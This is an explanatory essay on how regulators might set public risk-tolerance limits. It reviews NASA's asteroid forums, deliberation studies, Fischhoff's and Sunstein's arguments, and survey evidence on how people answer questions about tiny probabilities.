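In November 2014, NASA worked with a network of universities and science museums to ask lay people about its plans for asteroids. Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues (2015) report in *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* that 98 people attended a day-long forum in Phoenix and 88 attended one in Boston. The organisers chose participants to match their states' populations. They limited the number of people already active in space exploration, because NASA knew their views and they might have dominated the discussion. Participants received background reading in advance and watched videos and a planetarium show. They then talked in groups of six to eight, with a trained facilitator at each table and NASA experts on hand.

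The first session was about finding asteroids. Participants could keep the current system, extend the network of telescopes on the ground, or put telescopes in space, and 88% chose space. The second session was about what to do if an asteroid was coming. Participants considered ten scenarios, including one in which an asteroid big enough to kill everyone had a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in 20 years. Their options were civil defence, a spacecraft that would slowly pull the asteroid off course, a spacecraft that would ram it, a nuclear explosion, or doing nothing.

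People chose the nuclear option most often overall, but many were reluctant to use it unless a continental or global disaster was likely. Some rejected it on ethical and political grounds even when the asteroid would destroy the planet. These answers show that lay people can discuss an extreme and unfamiliar disaster in some detail, and that they care about how it is prevented as well as how many lives are saved.

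These results do not give a risk-tolerance figure, because participants chose between policies and did not have to say how unlikely an impact must be before society could stop worrying about it. A 10% chance is also a thousand times larger than 1 in 10,000, so their answers to that scenario do not show what they would tolerate at the levels regulators usually discuss.

NASA was the intended user, and that December the organisers sent it an interim report on another question from the forums, how to bring an asteroid into orbit around the moon. Participants preferred picking up a boulder to capturing a whole asteroid, by 76% to 24%. NASA chose the boulder in March 2015. It may have done so anyway, because participants' reasons, such as proven technology and a better choice of target, would also have appealed to engineers.

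The two cities also provide a rough check on reliability. The shares voting for space telescopes to find asteroids were within one percentage point of each other. But 91% in Boston chose the boulder for the mission, compared with 62% in Phoenix, a far larger difference than chance would explain. The people may have differed, or the discussions may have gone differently. NASA would not have seen this difference if it had held only one forum. Tomblin and colleagues warned against treating the votes as a statistical picture of American opinion.

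### How discussion changes the answers

Discussion can change values a great deal, in either direction. In a 2011 study of tropical forests in the Solomon Islands by Kenter and colleagues, participants were at first willing to give up about 30% of their household income to protect what the forests provided. After group discussion and exercises, they would not trade the most important benefits for money. But in a 2002 Scottish study of wild geese by Douglas Macmillan and colleagues, people who discussed conservation at two meetings, a week apart, offered much less than people who answered in an interview. The islanders may have discovered how much they depended on the forest, while the Scots had time to consider their household budgets.

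Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on the future of a road through an Australian rainforest. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), they concluded that jurors changed their minds more while taking in information and thinking about it than during the formal discussion that followed. If that holds elsewhere, a regulator might get much of the benefit of a citizens' jury by giving people good evidence and a few days to think. However, the jury was small, and people may think harder when they know they will have to defend their views.

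Beattie, Covey and colleagues tried discussion before their road safety interviews, but it did not make people's answers more sensitive to the size of the benefit.

A narrower spread of opinion is harder to interpret than a shift. Suppose two groups each start with members whose views range from 10 to 90 on some scale and average 50. After talking, everyone in one group says 30 and everyone in the other says 70. Each group now agrees perfectly, but the two are 40 points apart. Agreement within a group is therefore poor evidence that its members have found the right answer, and much weaker evidence than agreement between groups that never met. This is why the similarity of the Carnegie Mellon groups matters more than their satisfaction.

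There is less evidence on whether new values last. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss national issues. About a year later, those voters still differed from a control group in how they voted. This shows that deliberation can have lasting effects, but voting for a candidate differs from repeating a judgement about risk. EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results* describes a plan for a later trial of the Carnegie Mellon method, which would check people's satisfaction and how far individuals and groups agreed. Asking the same people to rank the risks again months later would instead test whether their rankings last, which matters for a limit meant to stand for decades.

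### Framing, loud voices and polarisation

Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result. The invitation to the Bay of Plenty meetings quoted a council planner who said that less than 27% of people were prepared for a disaster that could happen at any time, which may have made readers more cautious. NASA provided the expertise for the asteroid forums and reviewed the questions, although the organisers took responsibility for the material.

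No briefing is neutral, and surveys have the same problem because their questions must also describe the risk. An organiser can at least let people with opposing views check the material and let participants call their own witnesses. A stronger safeguard is to give separate groups different but equally accurate briefings. If one group hears that a plant has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident, and another hears that it has a 0.5% chance over 50 years, the limits they set should be about the same. If they aren't, the limits depend heavily on the wording.

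Small tables, trained facilitators and private votes all help to keep confident speakers from dominating a meeting, and the asteroid forums used all three. Researchers also observed the discussion at four tables in each city. But organisers can be wrong about who will sway a group. One New Zealand planner told Brown and colleagues of a worry that people hit by a storm would overwhelm the others with their experience, but those people turned out to be more tolerant of the risk in many ways. On the Wharekawa Coast, by contrast, Toka Tū Ake EQC reports that residents nearly always reached their limit before the officials who managed assets and emergencies did. The result of an exercise can therefore depend on who takes part, even if everyone gets a fair turn to speak.

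Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, has long argued that discussion makes like-minded people more extreme. In 2005, he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this with groups from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change and two other issues, the liberals mostly became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even when they answered privately. People within each group also disagreed less than before.

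Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues replied with much more evidence in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022). They examined 21 Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample receives balanced briefings and talks in small, moderated groups. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, they found no routine or strong polarisation, and no general drift towards the views of socially advantaged members. Mixed membership and moderation, both of which an organiser can control, probably explain much of the difference from Colorado.

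However, the members of a Deliberative Poll answer a private questionnaire and never have to agree, whereas the Colorado groups tried to reach a joint decision. A panel that must produce a single limit is closer to the Colorado groups in that respect. It would be safer to record each member's figure privately before and after the discussion, and to publish the range of these figures alongside the agreed one.

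## The case against taking a number from the public

Nearly all of these methods assume that the public has, or can form, a measurable level of tolerance, and that regulators should use it. Three of the psychologists behind the 1978 survey came to doubt that such a level exists. The legal scholar Sunstein thinks ordinary people make too many mistakes about risk for regulators to rely on their answers.

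### People accept options, not risks

In 1980, while the NRC was still looking for its safety goals, it received *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report by Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic, Ralph Keeney and Stephen Derby. They argued that nobody accepts a level of risk by itself. People choose between options, each with its own benefits, costs and dangers, and put up with the danger that comes with the option they prefer. They made the argument again in a book, *Acceptable Risk* (1981), and Gough later drew the same conclusion from the literature.

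Suppose two towns disinfect their drinking water with chlorine gas, which could leak. Town A's only alternative is to leave the water untreated, while town B could use liquid bleach.

| Town | Option | Yearly risk of death for each resident | Yearly cost for each resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chlorine gas | 1 in 100,000 | £5 |
| A | No treatment | 1 in 1,000 | £0 |
| B | Chlorine gas | 1 in 100,000 | £5 |
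| B | Liquid bleach | 1 in 10 million | £7 |

Town A should accept the gas, which cuts the risk a hundredfold for £5. Town B should reject it, because bleach would remove 99% of the danger for another £2 a year. At £2 million for each death prevented, that reduction is worth nearly £20 to each resident. If bleach cost £30 more than gas, town B should keep the gas.

No single limit gives the right answer in both towns. A limit of 1 in 100,000 allows the gas in both, and a stricter limit forbids it in both, which leaves town A drinking untreated water. A regulator could combine the limit with ALARP, which would require town B to switch to bleach. But the limit could still harm town A. If the gas carried a risk of 1 in 5,000, it would exceed HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for people near a large plant, yet banning it would make the residents five times as likely to die.

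Fischhoff's essay *Acceptable Risk* (1994), which has the same title as the book, gives examples from driving. Someone who accepts the risk of a journey may accept a greater risk to pass a slow car, or may wait until well after the bars close to drive home if waiting is little trouble. Fischhoff suggests it might be best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk" altogether.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran into the same difficulty. It read a court ruling on vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, as requiring it to determine an acceptable risk for each type of source, so it surveyed the risks that Americans face and the standards that other bodies had set. It reported in 1988 that "no fixed level of risk could be identified as acceptable in all cases". Acceptability could depend on whether the harm was reversible, whether the people exposed received compensation, and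 what the alternatives were. Fischhoff would have considered it a serious indictment of the regulatory system if agencies had demanded the same level of safety from very different technologies.

Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, also doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold. They observed that societies rarely make decisions about risk as such, and that nobody knew how much weight people gave to risk when deciding for or against a technology. Better data might reveal that weight, but no amount of data would produce one limit that suited both towns.

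### Preferences that people construct

Even if a researcher describes an option and its alternatives in full, people often have no answer ready when asked for the highest risk at which they would still choose it. They work one out during the interview, and the way the researcher asks affects their answer. Psychologists call such preferences constructed.

In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people's preference between two bets can depend on whether they are asked to choose one or to price each. In each pair, one bet offered a good chance of a small prize, and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first but put a higher price on the second. The researchers later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. When the two answers conflict, it's hard to say which bet someone values more.

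The 1991 study of British road injuries also produced very different values for the same injury, depending on whether people answered questions about payments or gambles. An official's choice of method would therefore largely determine how bad an injury was taken to be.

Fischhoff, like the supporters of deliberation, objected that ordinary surveys present people's "fragmentary opinions" as deeply held values. He wanted researchers to balance the influences on respondents instead of trying to have no influence on them.

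Still, a constructed preference isn't necessarily arbitrary, and Fischhoff pointed out that the measurement need not be perfect. Suppose different methods value preventing a death at between £1 million and £5 million. A device that costs £500,000 per death prevented is worth buying whichever method is used, and one that costs £20 million is not. The choice of method only affects decisions about devices that cost between £1 million and £5 million per death prevented.

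### Why regulators want a limit in advance

Regulators can reply that it would be impractical for HSE to ask the public to weigh the options at every hazardous site in Britain. Companies also need to know how safe a plant must be before they build it. If officials made a new political judgement for each plant, similar plants might face very different safety requirements.

In *Setting Standards*, Fischhoff (1984) gave three conditions for standards to work. A general standard must be better than deciding case by case, somebody must be able to justify the balance it strikes between risk and other factors, and officials must translate that balance faithfully into working rules. A limit for chemical depots might meet the first condition because depots have similar benefits and alternatives, but a single limit for depots, dams and reactors is much less likely to. The argument about options is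 therefore stronger against a universal figure than against one for a narrow class of decisions.

### Fischhoff's alternative

Fischhoff proposed in 1994 replacing a maximum risk with the rule that a technology should be acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everybody's gains and losses.

Suppose a waste plant saves each of a town's 100,000 residents £20 a year, but gives the 100 who live beside it a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year. The town saves £2 million a year and expects 0.1 deaths, a loss of £200,000 if each death is valued at £2 million. The plant passes a cost-benefit test but fails Fischhoff's test, because each neighbour receives £20 for a risk valued at £2,000. To pass Fischhoff's test, the plant would have to pay the neighbours about £200,000 a year in total or make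 them safer.

Fischhoff proposed that a random sample of citizens meet, rather like a jury, and work out general rules for how much benefit makes up for how much risk. Experts would then estimate the risks and benefits of each technology and apply the rules. This would leave the questions of value to the citizens and only technical work to the experts. Fischhoff did not want to ask the neighbours themselves for consent, because there are too many technologies for people to study each one, and neighbours with a veto could demand far more than they would normally consider fair.

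This proposal leaves officials with a good deal of power. Fischhoff would exclude people whose attitudes to risk are unreasonable in either direction, so somebody has to decide what is reasonable. An agency would also decide which considerations citizens may legally take into account, though he suggested it could keep a second set of accounts for the concerns it excluded.

The rules would also produce numbers. If the citizens decided that £20 a year makes up for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, that would be the highest risk they would tolerate for that benefit. They might tolerate more for a larger one. An analyst would have to measure benefits against the best alternative, or chlorine gas would pass in town B merely because it is better than untreated water. So Fischhoff's position allows a risk-tolerance figure as long as the people who set it know what they would get in return and what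 else they could have.

### Sunstein's case for expert analysis

In the late 1980s, the EPA compared the public's environmental worries with those of its experts. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, reports that the public's greatest health worries included hazardous waste sites, water pollution from industry, nuclear accidents and radioactive waste. The experts rated none of these as a high risk. They gave high ratings to indoor air pollution and to radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, which the public ranked lowest. The EPA noted with concern that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's priorities.

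Such a mismatch can lead to more deaths. Suppose an agency has £100 million, and preventing a death costs £20 million at waste sites but £1 million through work on radon. If public concern leads the agency to spend 80% on waste sites and the rest on radon, it prevents 24 deaths instead of the 100 it could prevent by spending everything on radon.

Sunstein blames the mismatch largely on mental shortcuts, especially the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake, then decline as memories fade. In one experiment by Slovic and his colleagues, participants were told that road accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated less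 dramatic ones such as diabetes and asthma. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that strong emotions such as fear also lead people to neglect probability. Sunstein adds that people talk more about vivid risks, which makes those risks more vivid still.

Sunstein (2005), in "Costs and Benefits", a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*, recommends cost-benefit analysis as a remedy for errors in thinking about risk. An official who has to write down the probability and size of a harm is less likely to overreact to a memorable accident. This argument doesn't depend on the aim of economic efficiency. Sunstein concludes that policy should generally follow "actual risk, not perceived risk", and that regulators should correct people's mistakes where they can and otherwise rely on the evidence.

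There is good evidence that people make mistakes about risk, but these are mostly mistakes about how often things happen. Even on that, Cole and Withey report that participants could consistently tell which of two causes of death was more common, provided it was more than twice as common. A question about tolerance also need not ask people to estimate frequencies. Sunstein's criticism applies to the 1978 participants, who had to judge current risks for themselves, but an organiser can give a panel the best estimates. His point about fear is harder to answer this way, since someone who neglects probabilities may also neglect the ones on the briefing sheet.

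### Value judgments in expert analysis

Experts also make judgements that no evidence can settle. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, wrote that even with plentiful statistics, somebody eventually has to use judgement to arrive at a policy. Sunstein accepts that science alone cannot determine what to do.

Even the choice of what to count is a judgement of this kind. Cole and Withey report that experts' ratings of risk followed the statistics on yearly deaths and little else. But deaths and years of life lost can rank hazards differently. HSE estimates that 35 years of life are lost in a typical fatal accident and 15 in a death from radiation-induced cancer. On those figures, 20 such cancer deaths take 300 years of life, while ten fatal accidents take 350 with half as many deaths. An expert can calculate both totals, but can't tell from expertise alone which one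 a government should try to reduce. Slovic argues that lay people often have other legitimate concerns, and that experts should respect this "rival rationality". Sunstein thinks Slovic's own findings about people's errors undermine that claim.

Sunstein allows exceptions to the sum of costs and benefits. He writes in *Costs and Benefits* that a protection that helps the poor might be worthwhile even if the rich lose somewhat more than the poor gain. According to a critical review of his book in America, he would also keep precaution as a principle for potentially catastrophic pollution. Both exceptions seem sensible, but someone must decide how much more the rich may lose and what counts as a catastrophe.

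Expert cost-benefit analysis also draws on the public's values. Analysts take the price of preventing a death from wages or surveys, so they keep ordinary people's trade-offs between money and safety but replace their estimates of danger with experts' estimates. This resembles Fischhoff's division of labour, although he would let citizens discuss the trade-offs first and would protect individuals who lose out.

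Experts could instead try to guess what the public values, but Fischhoff thought this unreliable. Risk professionals disagree about what the public wants, and they can easily report what they would like the public to want.

### Authority

Many people would object to a limit that experts imposed on them, even if it saved lives. Sunstein quotes then-Senator Joseph Biden, who said in 1994 that Americans knew coal dust killed more people than nuclear power but feared reactors more. Biden called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to suppose that people would change their values if they saw a cost-benefit analysis. Fischhoff thought it legitimate for people to care as much about how a decision is made as about the decision itself. He warned that his method would make disputes worse if officials used it in place of an acceptable political process.

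Elected politicians can give a limit authority without anyone asking the public for a probability. The ministers' decision about Canvey Island therefore had a reasonable claim to authority. The general rule that HSE derived from it had a much weaker claim, because ministers had considered the benefits and alternatives of one group of plants, and HSE applied the result to people living near other plants.

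## Whether people can answer questions about tiny probabilities

HSE's limits on individual risk range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million a year. The public can't help choose such limits if people react the same way to every probability in that range. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, listed "minuscule probabilities" among the unfamiliar terms that can leave people without settled values. Researchers have most often used surveys of willingness to pay to test how people respond to such probabilities.

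### The proportionality test

Someone who would pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death should pay about £2 to remove a 1 in a million risk. If they offer £18 instead, their first answer implies a value of a statistical life of £2 million and their second implies £18 million. A researcher can therefore get a value nine times higher by asking about the smaller risk.

The tolerated level of risk changes by the same factor. At the plant that could kill 100 people, equipment that halved the risk for £10,000 a year was worthwhile if the annual chance of an accident was at least 1 in 10,000. At £18 million per death prevented, it would be worthwhile if the chance was at least 1 in 90,000.

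Payments need not be exactly proportional to the reduction in risk, because each payment leaves people a little poorer. James Hammitt estimated the size of this effect in an essay in *Stated Preference*, the Environmental Law Institute's proceedings of an October 2000 workshop. He imagined an American with an income of $40,000, a 28 in 10,000 chance of dying that year and a value of a statistical life of $5 million. This person would pay almost $500 to reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000, and nearly $1,000, or 2.5% of their income, to reduce it by 2 in 10,000. Studies suggest that the value people put on safety falls no faster than their income, so they should still pay at least 1.95 times as much for twice the reduction.

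At the workshop, the economist Richard Carson called proportionality nice but not essential. He said it follows from the textbook model of risk, that other models exist, and that evidence from real markets is either absent or inconsistent with it. He would be disturbed only if people refused to pay any more for a larger reduction. Hammitt replied that, without proportionality, somebody could argue for splitting a safety programme into small packets. In the example above, ten separate reductions of 1 in a million would be worth £180, while one reduction of 1 in 100,000 would be worth £20, though the total reduction is the same. Hammitt's argument is stronger if the answers will be used as a price, because a regulator can't defend a price that depends on how the programme is divided.

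### What the surveys found

Hammitt and John Graham reviewed every survey they could find since 1980 that asked people to pay for a numerically stated reduction in a health risk. Of the 25 studies in their 1999 review, only 14 showed how payments changed with the size of the reduction. In six of the eight that concerned the risk of death, people paid significantly more for larger reductions, but in all eight the payments rose much less than the reductions did. The six studies of non-fatal risks gave similar results.

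Some of these studies asked the same people about both reductions, so respondents could see that one was larger. In the 1982 British coach survey, 42% of respondents offered the same amount for a reduction of 4 in 100,000 as for one of 7 in 100,000, and 8% offered more for the smaller reduction.

Hammitt and Graham also ran their own telephone surveys, which Alan Krupnick and colleagues describe in the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999). Respondents would pay only 23% more for an air bag that reduced their risk of death by twice as much. In another version, one reduction was 50% larger than the other, and payments differed by just 6%. Many respondents evidently struggled with the numbers, since 32% did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. Hammitt and Graham told some respondents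 that a risk of 20 in 100,000 is like 105 minutes in a year, but this analogy did not make payments more sensitive to the size of the reduction.

### Why the answers hardly change

People may treat a small risk as zero, or exaggerate it. In a laboratory experiment by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey (1993), people bid for insurance against losing money. When the chance of a loss was 1%, many bid nothing while others bid far more than the loss they could expect on average, so hardly anyone's bid was close to the mean.

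Rounding down can lead people to pay the same amount for different reductions in risk if they care only about reaching a risk they regard as zero. Hammitt gives the example of someone who sees a yearly risk of 28 in 10,000 as real but 27 in 10,000 as zero. They would pay to get down to 27 but nothing more to get down to 26. Someone who ignores small reductions, however, would pay nothing for a reduction of 1 in a million and something for a reduction of 1 in 100,000, so their payments would rise faster than the reduction. Since payments rose too slowly in all 14 studies, ignoring small reductions can't be the main explanation.

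Strong feelings may also make people less sensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock.

| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
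| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The payments to avoid losing money rose 18-fold, while those to avoid the shock rose by less than half. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people who picture a disturbing outcome respond more to its possibility than to its probability. If this applies to disasters, which are more frightening than a brief shock, people might demand almost as much protection at 1 in a million as at 1 in 1,000. The experiment did not test this, because its smallest probability was 1%.

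When asked to supply a probability, many people seem to say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin reached this conclusion in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) after finding that people answered "50" less often when they marked a scale printed from 0 to 100% than when they answered an open question. A few such answers can distort an average. If 90 people put a risk at 1 in a million and ten say "fifty-fifty", the average is 5%, but the median is still 1 in a million. Reporting medians is therefore safer, unless a large share of people answer this way.

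People may also lack anything to compare a small number with. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) described a chemical plant with a yearly chance of a fatal accident of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one of these figures judged the plant much the same whichever one they saw. Brief comparisons with other risks did not help much. People began to distinguish the plants when they also read fairly detailed descriptions of car accidents with different probabilities, which gave them a feeling for different points on the scale.

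Kip Viscusi has suggested a less worrying explanation, which is that respondents combine the stated number with what they already believe. Suppose someone expects safety devices to cut their risk by about 1 in 100,000, and gives equal weight to this belief and the researcher's figure. If the researcher also says 1 in 100,000, their estimate stays the same, but if the researcher says 1 in a million, it falls to 0.55 in 100,000. They would then sensibly pay only 1.8 times as much for a reduction that the researcher thinks is ten times as large. An analyst could correct for this only by finding out what each respondent believed beforehand.

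### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity. Bridget Williams, in a post written with FRI, describes an accompanying survey of college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. FRI's report on the tournament gives results for 912 graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the tournament experts' 6%.

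In a follow-up survey, FRI asked the same pool of people the question in a different form. Respondents saw ten examples of probabilities, such as the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), of being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and of a random American newborn becoming president (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in X in a "1 in X" chance.

| Median estimate by 2100 | In percentages | As "1 in X", with examples | Difference |
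|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

A plausible reason is that people who answer in percentages rarely go below 1%. To give the second answer as a percentage, a respondent would have to write 0.0000067%. The examples may matter as much as the format, because someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may think they are expected to answer in the millions. FRI changed both at once, so its results cannot separate their effects. Researchers could separate them by showing the same examples to people who answer in percentages, and by giving other people the "1 in X" format with only common events as examples.

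Both questions asked how likely extinction is rather than how much risk of it people would tolerate. Still, the shift matters for any comparison between a danger and a limit. Suppose a society tolerated a 1 in a million chance of some catastrophe by 2100. If people estimated the danger at 5%, it would be 50,000 times the limit, but if the same people estimated it at 1 in 15 million, it would be well below the limit. A question about the limit itself also requires people to give a very small number, and there is no obvious reason why the format would affect that answer less.

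### Dots, ladders and squares

Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham tried to convey small risks with a visual aid. Between November 1998 and March 1999, they recruited a national sample of Americans by telephone, mailed them the aid and called back to interview them. They offered each person a side-impact air bag at one price, then at a higher or lower price depending on the reply. The air bag would reduce the yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2.0 to 1.5 in 10,000 for some people, and from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000 for others. The second group should have been willing to pay about twice as much, because their risk would fall by twice as much.

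The researchers divided respondents at random between three visual aids and no aid. Two of the aids were risk ladders, on which each rung stands for a higher risk and familiar dangers such as fires and lightning mark some of the rungs. On a logarithmic ladder, equal steps multiply the risk by equal amounts, so that 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 are as far apart as 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The other ladder was linear. The third aid was a large sheet with 25,000 dots. Hammitt's essay gives these results for 1,104 people:

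| Visual aid | Median payment, smaller reduction | Median payment, larger reduction | Ratio | Implied values of a statistical life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $232 | $256 | 1.10 | $4.6m and $2.6m |
| Linear ladder | $279 | $383 | 1.37 | $5.6m and $3.8m |
| Logarithmic ladder | $207 | $342 | 1.65 | $4.1m and $3.4m |
| Dots | $159 | $306 | 1.93 | $3.2m and $3.1m |

With the dots, payments were very close to proportional to the size of the risk reduction. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) concluded that both the dots and the logarithmic ladder gave results consistent with proportionality, while the linear ladder made people respond more to the size of the reduction, but still less than proportionally.

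This is the best evidence that people can give coherent answers about small risks, but each group had fewer than 300 people. The 95% confidence interval for the dots' ratio is about 1.3 to 2.9, so the experiment can't show that dots work better than the logarithmic ladder. The aids also changed how much people would pay for the same reduction in risk. For the smaller reduction, the implied values ranged from $3.2 million to $5.6 million. Proportional answers can still be too high or too low, and Hammitt himself calls proportionality necessary but not sufficient for a valid answer.

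People in the experiment valued two reductions in annual risk, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000. None of them had to value a change of 1 in a million, which the dots could hardly show. Each sheet has 25,000 dots, so showing one dot in a million would take 40 sheets.

Krupnick, Alberini and colleagues had less success with a grid. In 1999 they surveyed 930 people aged 40 to 75 in Hamilton, Ontario, about a product that would reduce their risk of death over ten years. They chose ten years because focus groups had found risks over a short period hard to grasp, and because the longer period made the numbers larger. Respondents practised filling in and erasing squares on a grid of 1,000, and the researchers tested their understanding before asking about reductions of 1 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000. The amounts people would pay were still not proportional to the reductions. *How Much Will People Pay for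 Longevity* (Krupnick 2001) reports values of a statistical life from about C$1.2 million to C$3.8 million, depending on the size of the reduction. If those are the values for the two reductions, people would pay only about 1.6 times as much for a reduction five times as large.

People did better on Carson's weaker test. *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues, 2001) compared the Ontario survey with an American one and found that people in both were willing to pay more for larger risk reductions.

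Poor understanding does not explain all the odd answers. Many people in Ontario would pay nothing, and Maureen Cropper, one of the researchers, said they were not especially likely to have trouble with probabilities. According to the Environmental Law Institute's account of her remarks, those later asked why typically said they could not afford the product or thought the reduction was too small. The second reason may be a considered judgement that 1 in 1,000 over ten years is not worth bothering about. If so, a better diagram would not and should not change it.

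### Comparisons, logarithms and training

Comparisons can convey much smaller probabilities than dots can. In the chemical plant experiments, they helped people tell apart risks as small as 1 in 10 million. However, the researchers supplied the numbers in those experiments. When people are asked for the highest risk they would tolerate, they have to choose the number themselves, and the comparisons may influence their choice. People might give different limits if shown a ladder marked from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 than if shown one that continues to 1 in a billion.

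Comparisons can also mislead when they cover different periods or outcomes. Corso and her colleagues used an American's yearly chance of being killed by lightning, which they put at 1 in 5 million, while FRI used a lifetime figure of 1 in 300,000. A respondent who remembers only that a risk is "about as likely as lightning" could be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

Somebody could instead express probabilities on a scale that avoids long strings of zeros. *The Improbability Scale* defines such a scale as

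improbability = −log₁₀(*p*)

where *p* is the probability. Each extra point means that an event is ten times less likely, so 1 in 10,000 scores 4 and 1 in a million scores 6. Being struck by lightning within a year scores 5.4, and winning the American Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. These numbers are easy to remember, but people may take a 6 to be half as bad again as a 4 when the probabilities differ a hundredfold. The good results with a logarithmic ladder do not settle this, because respondents saw it as a picture alongside familiar risks. The proposal gives examples down to about 1 in 600 million, which is not evidence that lay people can use the scale at that level.

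Training has had modest effects. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that they were right. When people gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time. Someone who claims a one in a million chance of being wrong may mean little more than "I'm sure". The researchers then began a new experiment with a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds. Extreme odds became less common, but participants still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 for about a third of their answers, and only 83% of those answers were right, when at least 98% should have been. The lecture taught people to express doubts about their own knowledge, which is not quite the same as judging a stated danger of 1 in a million. Longer training might do better.

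Researchers can also avoid tiny probabilities. In the 1997 interviews behind the British value of a statistical life, people compared treatments that carried at least a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. But the analysts had to assume that preferences at that level also hold for risks a hundred or a thousand times smaller.

### Checking for consistency

Researchers can detect inconsistent answers even when they can't prevent them, for example by asking separate groups about reductions of different sizes. Asking the same people about both sizes is an easier test to pass, because they may scale up their earlier answer to look consistent. The 42% who gave equal answers in the coach survey failed this easier test. In an "adding-up" test, one group values a small reduction, another values a further small reduction, and a third values both together. The third group's average payment should equal the sum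 of the other two groups' averages.

Deciding what to do with people who fail is harder. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a response to FRI's plans for further research, suggests leaving out forecasters who understand small probabilities poorly, or giving their answers less weight. That is reasonable when the aim is an accurate forecast, but when the aim is to set a public limit on risk, it would mean ignoring people who have to live with the danger. If a third of the public can't tell which of two small fractions is larger, leaving them out would also make the sample unrepresentative. It would be fairer to show people where their answers conflict and let them make changes, as the Carnegie Mellon method does with rankings.

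The same checks would work for a question about tolerance. An organiser could name a probability and ask whether people would tolerate a plant that dangerous, varying the figure between groups from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. If people are attending to the probability, far more should agree at 1 in 10 million than at 1 in 1,000. Giving half of each group the figure as a percentage and the other half as "1 in X" would show whether the format affected answers more than the probability did. None of the experiments above tested a tolerated limit this way, so there is little basis for treating a public answer of "one in a million" as meaningfully different from "one in 100,000".

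## Whether dread, unfamiliarity and large accidents justify stricter limits

People who cannot name a probability they would tolerate may still have firm views about which hazards need tighter limits. Many, for example, fear nuclear reactors more than roads. Regulators sometimes set stricter limits for large accidents because they assume the public wants them, and the Dutch criterion line is especially strict about such accidents. To justify stricter limits for feared hazards or large accidents, a regulator needs to know what the fear consists of and whether people want large accidents to count for more than their death toll.

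### The two factors behind the ratings

In the 1978 survey, participants also rated the 30 activities on nine seven-point scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death would be immediate and how well scientists understand the danger. Many of the scales overlapped, as voluntariness and control did.

Researchers use factor analysis to summarise such overlaps. They average the ratings for each hazard, calculate how strongly each pair of scales correlates across the hazards, and look for a few combined scales, called factors, that account for most of the differences. Each original scale then has a loading on each factor, which is the correlation between the two. Fox-Glassman and Weber found these loadings when they repeated the survey in 2013:

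| High end of the scale | Unknown factor | Dread factor |
|---|---|---|
| Dreaded | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Kills many people at once | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Controllable | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Certain to be fatal | −0.70 | 0.67 |
| Involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Delayed | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Old and familiar | −0.88 | −0.31 |

The square of a loading is the share of a scale's variation that the factor accounts for. Averaged over the nine scales, the unknown factor accounts for 47% of the variation and dread for 37%, so two scores per hazard capture 84% of the variation in the nine scales. In the version Slovic popularised in a 1987 article, dread also includes an unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and the unknown factor includes unobservable effects.

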